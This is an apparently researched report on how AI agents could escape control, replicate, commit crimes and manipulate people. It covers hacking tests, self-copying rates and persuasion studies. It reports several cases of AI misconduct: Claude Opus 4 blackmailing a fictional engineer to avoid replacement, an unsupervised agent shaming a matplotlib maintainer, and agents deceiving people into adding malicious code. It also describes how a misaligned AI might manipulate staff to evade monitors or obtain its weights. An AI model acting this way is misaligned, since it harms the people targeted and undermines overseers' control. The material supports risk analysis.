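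A security team might have interrupted some of the attacks, but it would have had to act quickly. Hugging Face took about two days to lock out the agents in July, and a five-hour attack would have been over by then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

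AI models' hacking ability improved rapidly over the year. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models available by the end of January on individual hacking exercises. The models solved many easy and moderate exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from their own errors. Ten months later, two models completed whole attacks on a hardened network in every finished attempt.

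Surviving for months would be harder for an agent than carrying out a five-hour attack. METR estimated that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete software tasks that take a professional about six and a half hours, but only half the time. At 80% reliability, it could complete only tasks that take 55 minutes. Liu and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, while Air and colleagues cite a more recent figure of four months. If growth continued from GPT-5.2, agents would complete tasks of one working month half the time in late 2028 at the slower rate, or in the summer of 2027 at the faster one. Both dates are rough because software tasks do not include opponents trying to shut the agent down.

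Zero Energy did not test whether the models could copy themselves, and OpenAI can switch off the computers that run them. A developer would not have that control over an open-weight model, and one could reach the same level during 2027 if the Singapore Consensus is right about how far such models lag. It might need many more GPUs than the small Qwen models do, so fewer computers could run it.

### Crimes that people have already run with AI

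Criminals and spies have used AI agents in real attacks since at least 2025. People directed the agents in all the cases below, so the cases are evidence of what agents can do, not of a loss of control.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, so one person could do work that would previously have needed a team.

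The case covers several steps an uncontrolled agent would need to take to support itself, including choosing a price. But a person had started the campaign and would have collected any payments, and Anthropic could close the accounts involved.

Three months later, Anthropic disclosed a larger espionage campaign, which it had detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, collecting credentials and sorting stolen data.

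That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, but it is a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on people. The operators chose the targets, and Guan and colleagues note that people intervened at four to six critical decisions in each campaign. People also had to catch Claude's mistakes, since it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Some security specialists criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical detail for others to check its account.

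Anthropic needed about ten days to map the operation and close the accounts. It could do this because the attackers depended on its servers and it could see their requests. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record with a developer, so public cases probably overrepresent crimes committed with closed models.

Early reports of crime committed with open-weight models can also be wrong. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which used an open-weight model. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a website that checks files for malicious software. It showed that such a program was feasible, but it had no victims.

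### Abilities that nobody has seen together

So far, the models that are best at hacking are different from the ones that can copy themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network, but its weights are on OpenAI's systems. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself to another computer, but researchers have shown this only on servers with simple flaws and no defences. An agent with both abilities would either have escaped from a leading developer with its weights or be built on a much better open-weight model.

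Outside the laboratory, AI agents came closest to copying and supporting themselves in the attack on Hugging Face, but they used OpenAI's computing power throughout and did not set up their own model elsewhere. They also did not need to earn money.

Income is the least tested part. None of these experiments had an agent extort a victim, collect the payment, launder it and rent new computers with the proceeds. None tested a self-copying agent against a security team that was removing its copies. An agent might manage each step some of the time and still fail to last, because it would have to keep finding new computers faster than defenders took the old ones away.

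A human criminal could fill many of these gaps. Someone with working bank accounts, experience laundering money and a few rented GPUs could start a self-copying agent even if it could not yet support itself financially. If the agent then spread to computers outside the criminal's control, arresting the criminal would not stop it.

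## How well can AI systems manipulate people, and at what scale?

In text conversations, AI systems now persuade people better than expert debaters and professional fundraisers do, as long as the other person keeps reading. Their influence shrinks greatly when people are free to ignore the subject. Most of the research concerns political opinions. Much less of it covers fraud against individuals or pressure on people with access to important systems, although either can succeed with a single victim.

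*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting fear. In the paper's experiments, which involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was given a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when its instructions did not ask for any, compared with 30.3% when they did. The instructions to manipulate did not make the model significantly more effective in those conversations, but they sometimes did in conversations about investments and food supplements. The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

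### Persuading a public

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and later published in *Science*. They paid 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

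GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when participants read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open-weight model improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So someone who wanted a persuasive model that no company could switch off would not have needed a very large one.

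*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in the same month, that tested persuasion about candidates in real elections. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans had probably heard so much about both candidates that new arguments had less effect.

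Even the smaller American effects are large by the standards of politics. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of television-style campaign adverts that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. But the shift was on a 100-point scale of support, and most people can move a few points without changing their vote.

The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Across the British experiments, fact-checking found 81% of the models' claims accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under such conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16%.

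However, the models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A model pushed to produce many claims may run out of true ones. In Lin's study, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful.

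### AI against expert persuaders

Three experiments in 2026 compared AI with competitive debaters or professional canvassers, and a fourth measured donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which participants did not know whether their partner was a person. AI models moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (four of them world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. No individual debater did better than the AI, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

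The AI won mainly through speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

If this explanation is right, the advantage may be smaller in speech, because an AI voice on the telephone cannot talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. The experiments covered only text, so they don't settle this. Participants were also poor judges of what they read. Those whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied.

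In the fourth experiment, people were asked to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21 pence.

The effects fade at different speeds, and a small part can last for months:

| What the conversation was about | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
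|---|---|---|
| Political issues, Britain, 2025 study | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Presidential candidates, United States | One month | About a third |
| Political issues, Britain, 2026 study | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Charity donations, Britain | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives the American figure. The 14% in the third row amounts to 1.9 points on the 100-point scale. By then, the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

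Results for one model may not apply to another. According to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and xAI's Grok was the least. Telling a model to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT much less so.

### From opinions to actions

The panics and riots of the past decade did harm because people acted, often on fears they already had, so studies that measure actions are more relevant to this danger than studies of opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised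 the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was the best or nearly the best way to change opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16 points. A version that could combine several techniques, such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when to act, raised signing the most, by 24 points.

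Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who already had. Someone who wanted to start a bank run or a riot would mainly need to get people to act on what they already felt, because they could look for people who were already frightened or angry. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, and none of these experiments asked for anything as demanding or risky as withdrawing savings or joining a crowd.

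### Why the effect shrinks when people can ignore the speaker

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates persuasion into two steps, in which a person has to encounter the message and then accept it. A paid conversation guarantees the first step. If a conversation raises support by 10 points but only one person in a hundred chooses to have it, average support rises by 0.1 points.

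Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of this outside a survey, a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it in their daily lives. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an unchanged chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

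Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion shifted it by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

This is partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income, which came up in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page to make it come up more often.

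But the argument's rarity explains only part of the difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for participants who never saw the argument, the estimated effect doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention in an answer about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a debate. The median hidden conversation had 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the median open one.

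Participants with the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but the manipulation would then be easier to detect. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and users noticed the same day.

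The experiment may underestimate what a determined manipulator could do, because Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. It may also overestimate the effect, because they paid people to use the chatbot at least ten times a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. A hidden campaign could therefore have a larger or smaller effect, but these choices can't easily explain a tenfold gap.

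Realistic tests remain rare because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, they raise ethical problems. One such test caused a public outcry in 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum. They reported in a draft paper that the comments changed minds several times as often as human comments did, but after the outcry they did not publish the paper. The forum's users invite counterarguments, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI can persuade people who haven't asked to be challenged.

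An uncontrolled agent would have more difficulty reaching people than a company that owns a popular chatbot, because it would start without an audience. It would have to attract followers, buy adverts or write to strangers. Russian social media accounts did reach millions of Americans in 2016, but had no measurable effect on how those people voted.

### Fraud against individuals

Fraud needs neither a large audience nor a lasting change of mind, so the fading that limits political persuasion offers little protection against it.

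The best-known figure on AI and fraud comes from Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, which gave AI-written phishing emails a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. The same two percentages appear in a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants. The 54% was for emails that an AI system tailored to each recipient using information it found online, and the 12% was for generic phishing emails.

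A third group in Heiding's experiment received emails written by human experts, and 54% of them clicked, the same share as for the AI-written emails. The AI only matched skilled people, so much of the 4.5-fold difference between its emails and the generic ones probably comes from personalization. The main change is in cost. Few criminals could afford to have an expert study every target for a single email, but an AI system can study thousands of targets.

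Click rates also vary widely with the audience and the message. In 2025, the news agency Reuters worked with Heiding to send emails written by popular chatbots to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. After clicking, a victim may still have to enter a password or approve a payment for the fraud to succeed, and many stop before doing so.

Romance scams take longer, because the criminal spends weeks winning a victim's affection before asking for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations and found that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over. Many of these operations already used AI models.

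Gressel and colleagues had participants exchange messages for a week with a human operator and with an AI, without telling them which was which. Participants trusted the AI more, and when each made a request at the end, 46% complied with the AI's and 18% with the human's. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study was small, the request was harmless and the operators were not professional criminals. The result still suggests that an AI can keep up a false relationship for days. This matters because human labour has limited how many victims a gang can handle at once, and some gangs have held trafficked people captive to do the work.

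Criminals also imitate faces and voices. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-made imitations of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that Europol, the FBI and the EU's cybersecurity agency have all described criminals using such imitations in scams. It adds that North Korean spies have used manipulated images to pass identity checks of the kind an uncontrolled agent would also face.

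Impersonation was already very profitable. In 2024, the FBI received about 21,400 complaints of business email compromise, the type of crime that includes invoice fraud, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors of all kinds that year, though this total may overlap with the FBI's.

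Neither total shows how much of the loss involved AI, and many victims never report fraud. A rise in losses would therefore be weak evidence that AI caused it, since criminals could also have recruited more people or chosen richer victims.

### Pressure on people who hold access

An AI agent trying to escape its developer's control might not need to defeat the developer's security if it could manipulate an employee into helping it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that this danger should be taken seriously. The paper defines a misaligned AI as one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, and it considers such a system inside an AI company, where many employees talk to it every day.

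An AI system could bribe or blackmail an employee, give them false information, or persuade them that disabling a safeguard was right. It could also earn trust through months of useful work, then repeatedly ask for a little more access, saying this would speed up safety research. Each request could look like part of its ordinary work, so a monitor that searches for malicious code could miss them all.

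Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned system would probably try to manipulate employees, that it would probably succeed within a few years unless companies prepared for it, and that success could lead to catastrophe.

The step with the most evidence is whether an AI system would try to manipulate people. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 information that a fictional engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it little choice except blackmail or accepting replacement, so the figure does not predict how often a model would do this in normal use. Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026 provide stronger evidence because agents tried to trick real people into adding malicious code to a software project. Those agents were pursuing an assigned task, which suggests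 that a system could manipulate people without aiming to escape.

The evidence on whether AI manipulation would succeed is indirect. Dassanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which models matched or beat people at persuasion, and others in which models built trust or got participants to click on a suspicious link. They thought 2025 models were unlikely to be capable of advanced attacks, and noted that nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate someone into disabling oversight or handing over its weights.

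The contests against debaters have since strengthened the case that models can argue well enough. But persuading a stranger to change their mind about a policy is very different from persuading an engineer to break a rule when they could be fired for it. The engineer can take a day to think, ask a colleague or refuse to discuss it. However, the system could try many employees and would need to succeed only once.

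Human criminals have bribed and deceived workers into helping them reach company data and systems. In spring 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers to copy customers' data. The same spring, attackers broke into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating someone with legitimate access, and the company expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Both attacks relied on help from people in junior or outside roles rather than senior engineers.

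**Would success lead to catastrophe?** This step is the most speculative. If an employee copied a model's weights to an outside server, the model would still have to sustain itself there, and no agent has yet shown it can do that while others try to stop it. A company might also do harm without the model escaping if its staff had slowly come to see safety rules as a nuisance, though it would be very hard to prove that an AI had caused the change.

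The argument depends heavily on the severity of the third step. Dassanayake and colleagues reason that even a modest chance of a successful attack deserves attention if the result could be catastrophic. That potential severity is a good reason for a company to test its staff and procedures, but it does not make an attack more likely.

### What coordinated personas add

A person with access can also face pressure from several directions at once. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan made helpful contributions to XZ Utils, a small compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained that its only maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. He gave Jia Tan more authority, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor to the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in took half a second longer than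 it should have, and he discovered the backdoor before it had spread widely.

The XZ operation took more than two years and needed only a few invented people. There is no evidence that AI was involved. An AI system could run many such operations at once, with invented people who remembered every earlier exchange.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe the political version in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They use "swarm" to mean a large group of AI-controlled personas that keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to find because they posted much the same message many times. Members of a swarm could instead disagree about details, make small talk and join different communities. The article warns about what is becoming possible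 rather than reporting an experiment, and the evidence for its three main concerns is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for simulated consensus. People often judge what is true or acceptable by what others seem to think, so a hundred fake people who agree may persuade someone when one good argument cannot. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news website a single false upvote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The experiment measured only comment ratings, so it does not show that fake agreement can change a vote or start a riot. But the result is consistent with the bank run of 2023, when depositors followed one another.

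Constant testing of messages seems to help moderately. A swarm could try many versions of a claim, see which one spread and drop the rest. In the British experiments of 2025, a model did something similar by choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. The model making the choice had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. A swarm would mostly see likes and replies, which are a poor substitute for those measurements.

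Using personal data to tailor political messages has had less effect than many people feared, adding 0.4 points in the same experiments. Personal data is more useful in invoice fraud and similar crimes, where stolen details make the lie believable.

Swarms could also make it easier to reach people. Their personas can join any public conversation on social media, whereas a chatbot has to wait for a user to raise a subject. The personas' posts still have to compete with everything else in people's feeds, and platforms can remove accounts they identify as fake.

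### Who directed the known campaigns?

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. People chose the clients, causes and characters, while Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

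By 2026, covert influence operations had also reportedly begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, as some political campaigns do openly. Hackenburg and colleagues report this, citing a threat report that Anthropic published in September. Experiments found such conversations more persuasive than a fixed message, but the existence of these operations is not evidence that they persuaded anyone.

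People set the aims of all these influence operations and of the frauds described above. Known manipulation attempts by agents that nobody was directing have been much smaller and targeted individuals rather than the public. Besides the tests at the AI Security Institute, the clearest case involves matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts.

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI and tried to shame him into accepting the change. The agent's operator later wrote anonymously that they had left it largely unsupervised and had not told it to attack anyone.

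Nobody can fully verify the operator's account. If it is true, the agent acted outside its authorisation with nobody steering it, although the operator could have stopped it after noticing what it was doing. Shambaugh did not give in, and the agent later apologised. The attempt was clumsy and public, but it pressured someone who decides what goes into software that many other programs use.

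## How quickly could the harm grow, and how would crime and manipulation feed each other?

The agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer acted alone, and the harm stayed small. We can use simple arithmetic to estimate when such harm would outpace the response, but the calculation has to combine measured figures with assumptions because nobody has measured how fast uncontrolled agents multiply outside a laboratory.

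### Doubling times and detection lags

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start and T is the doubling time. The exponent, t/T, is the number of doublings. With a doubling time of one day, one copy becomes two after a day, four after two days and 1,024 after ten.

The detection lag determines how many doublings take place before anyone responds. In July 2026, 11 days passed between agents reaching the internet and the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. Those agents were not copying themselves, so this table uses assumed doubling times to show how much agents could multiply in the same 11 days if they did copy themselves.

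| Assumed doubling time | Growth in 11 days | Growth in 5.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2,048-fold | 45-fold |
| One week | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |

Halving the lag halves the number of doublings, which reduces the total to its square root. Earlier detection therefore prevents far more harm when growth is fast than when it is slow. An 11-day lag could be almost harmless or disastrous, depending on the doubling time, which defenders might learn only afterwards.

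### Running out of targets

Real outbreaks stop doubling because they run out of machines to infect. A standard equation includes this limit:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines, and N now means the total number of machines the software can infect. dI/dt is the speed at which I grows. β (beta) is the number of new infections each infected machine causes per day, or per hour, while almost every target is still uninfected. The part in brackets is the share of targets still uninfected.

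At first that share is close to 1, so the outbreak grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β. Once half the targets are infected, each infected machine causes new infections at half the original rate. Staniford and colleagues fitted a growth curve of this form to Code Red.

If only 1,000 machines are suitable and infections initially double every day, one infected machine leads to about 670 after 11 days, instead of the 2,048 that constant doubling would produce. The largest daily increases come around day ten, so the outbreak would look most alarming when its percentage growth rate had already halved. The equation also assumes that all targets are equally easy to infect and that nobody removes any copies.

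### How many copies does each copy make?

An outbreak grows only if each copy, on average, makes more than one new copy before it fails or defenders remove it. This average, m, is the number of attempts a copy makes multiplied by the success rate:

m = a × p

If m is 2, one copy leads to two, then four, then eight. If m is 0.5, 100 copies lead to 50, then 25, and the outbreak dies out. If m is exactly 1, each copy only replaces itself. The same rule determines how far a rumour spreads.

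Air and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of its attempts. At that rate, a copy must make more than three attempts on suitable machines to produce more than one new copy on average. With four attempts, the average number of new copies per copy (m) is about 1.33, and ten generations turn one copy into about 18. With two attempts, m is about 0.67, and ten generations reduce 100 copies to about two.

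The number of attempts needed varies greatly with the success rate:

| Measured case | Success rate | Attempts at which m reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, installing a Qwen model | 81% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, counting refusals as failures | 27% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at the second server in a chain | 9% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at the third server | 6% | 16 |

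Only attempts on machines that can run the model count towards its replication. Breaking into a thousand ordinary laptops would not create one independent copy of a model that needs a data-centre GPU.

The number of attempts also depends on how long a copy survives. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour and the agent never had to search for a target, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that survived for four hours would slightly more than replace itself, but one that survived for only two hours would not.

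Luck matters while there are few copies. Even with four attempts per copy, a single copy would have about a 20% chance of failing every time. If all attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that the copy and all its descendants eventually die out is about 43%. With ten copies at the start, that chance falls far below 1%. If one escaped agent disappeared, that would therefore be weak evidence that the next one would too.

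Published estimates of m depend heavily on assumptions about contacts and recovery. *AgentWorm* (2026) studies malicious instructions that spread between AI agents. It multiplies an assumed five contacts per round by measured success rates of 40% to 84%, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per round. But if operators clean only 5% of infected agents each round, an infected agent has many rounds to infect others, and the estimate rises to between 21 and 32. Under that assumption, about 95% of agents would end up infected even with the most resistant model. If operators cleaned half the infected agents each round, the share would be 37% to 58%.

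These are projections, not observed outbreaks. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that researchers must estimate the equivalent of m for each deployment rather than take it directly from a single-step test. The same caution applies to laboratory success rates for self-replication.

An average can also hide large differences between copies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates malicious instructions that spread when people share documents written by their AI assistants. In the simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The average number of new infections per infected assistant fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, so the total grew at a roughly steady rate instead of exponentially.

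### Why the laboratory worm did not grow exponentially

The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built also grew at a roughly steady rate at first, then more slowly. The runs began with one copy and ended after seven days with an average of about 21, including the original. An exponential curve through those two points would have a doubling time of about 1.6 days, but it would fit the outbreak poorly.

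Halfway through the week, the exponential curve gives fewer than five copies, while steady growth gives about 11. After two weeks, the exponential curve gives about 460 copies, although the network has only 33 machines. It therefore understates the early danger and greatly exaggerates the later growth.

Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining machines. The worm succeeded in all 15 of its attempts to take over one machine, but in only 1 of 54 attempts on another. Its success rate was much lower once it had taken the easy targets, whereas the standard equation treats all targets as equally difficult.

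Two features of the experiment may explain why growth was not exponential even at the start. The copies reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine, which left fewer targets for each new copy. Their shared GPUs could also handle only about ten requests at a time for each run, so twenty copies could not plan twice as fast as ten. Guan and colleagues did not test either explanation. Growth might be closer to exponential on a larger network where the worm could capture its own GPUs, but we cannot tell from this experiment.

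### Could a larger group grow when a small one shrinks?

So far, the success rate has not depended on the number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens if agents become more successful by working together.

Their model compares the agents a group gains with those it loses. In each period, every agent makes an attempt that succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ (kappa) agents on average, and the group loses a share μ (mu) of its members. The group grows if κ × q is greater than μ. For example, if each success adds one agent and defenders remove 20% of agents per period, the success rate must exceed 20% for the group to grow. When agents work alone, this condition does not depend on the group's size.

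In the model, collaborating agents are assumed to share discoveries, so a larger group succeeds more often. In one example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed more than 20% of the time to grow, so it shrinks if left alone. With the assumed benefit from collaboration, the success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger group grows even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call a similar threshold in animal populations a strong Allee effect.

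The threshold depends heavily on how much agents benefit from collaborating. In the illustration, doubling the number that represents this benefit would lower the threshold from 463 agents to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not estimate whether any current group is near the threshold. They also make growth easier by assuming that a larger group is no easier to detect, that computing power does not run out, and that one success lets every member of the group add more agents.

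There is little data to test the model. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face benefited from sharing discoveries, although they also interfered with one another. If collaboration helps even slightly, a safe result with 16 agents would not show that 10,000 are safe.

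### Copies, attempts and harm

The number of copies is only one part of the harm. Copies make attempts, such as break-ins or fraudulent messages, and only some attempts cause losses:

harm per day = copies × attempts per copy per day × success rate × average loss

Suppose ten copies of an AI agent each attempt 100 frauds a day, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Losses would average $10,000 a day. If each copy made 1,000 attempts a day instead, losses would rise to $100,000 a day without any new copies. If the number of copies and the attempts per copy both doubled every week, losses would double every three and a half days, provided the success rate and the loss per fraud stayed the same.

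Past cases show how differently the three can behave:

| Case | Copies | Attempts | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues' worm, average run | About 20 new copies | About 66 attacks on machines | None outside the laboratory |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | No known self-copying; OpenAI launched the agents | About 700 agents took part | Commands run on 41 servers, four private code collections taken |
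| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | No self-copying; a person directed the agent | At least 17 organisations lost data | Some demands above $500,000 |

Attempts can keep rising after copies have nearly stopped increasing, so a count of attacks can overstate how fast a worm is spreading. Over 15 runs, Guan and colleagues' worm attacked machines 996 times and took control 337 times, according to their results for individual machines. That is a success rate of about 34%, lower than the 44% they give in the text. The four hardest machines accounted for 222 of the attempts but only 10 of the successes.

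Harm can also rise suddenly after a single successful attack, as in the video-call fraud against Arup, or stay low while a program spreads copies of itself, as with the Conficker worm. Stolen data can cause losses months after the last copy of the program is gone.

### Stolen data makes deception more convincing

In 2025, criminals bribed Coinbase's support workers for customers' data so they could pose as Coinbase and persuade the customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. A caller who already knows someone's name, address and account balance sounds much more like the real company. The criminals obtained details of about 69,000 people, and Coinbase estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

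People planned and carried out the Coinbase fraud, as they do most invoice fraud. An uncontrolled agent would differ mainly in how much of the stolen material it could use. A gang that steals a million emails can read only a few of them, but an agent could search them all for unpaid bills, then write to each customer about a real bill in the seller's usual style.

This would probably increase the number of attempts more than the success rate, since AI-written emails in Fredrik Heiding's phishing experiment only matched those written by human experts. An agent would still have to use the data before the victims discovered the theft and warned their customers.

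### Deception yields credentials

In May 2017, many Gmail users received an email that appeared to share a Google document. It asked them to give an application access to their accounts. If they agreed, the application sent the same message to everyone in their contact list from their real address, which made the deception more convincing to the next recipients.

Google stopped the attack in about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could have been up to a million people. Under the formula for m, such a loop can grow quickly even with a low success rate. If the average victim has 200 contacts and 1% of them agree, each victim leads to two more. If only 0.4% agree, each victim leads to 0.8, and the attack dies out. These percentages are illustrative, since Google did not publish the actual success rate.

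The 2017 message was nearly the same every time, which made it easy to block. An agent could write a different message to each contact and answer their questions. It could also use a stolen credential for much more than sending email.

One run of Guan and colleagues' experiment shows how much a credential can help a group of agents. The researchers had accidentally left administrator passwords in the worm's files. The worm found them and shared them among its copies, and it began spreading much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They excluded this run from their main results.

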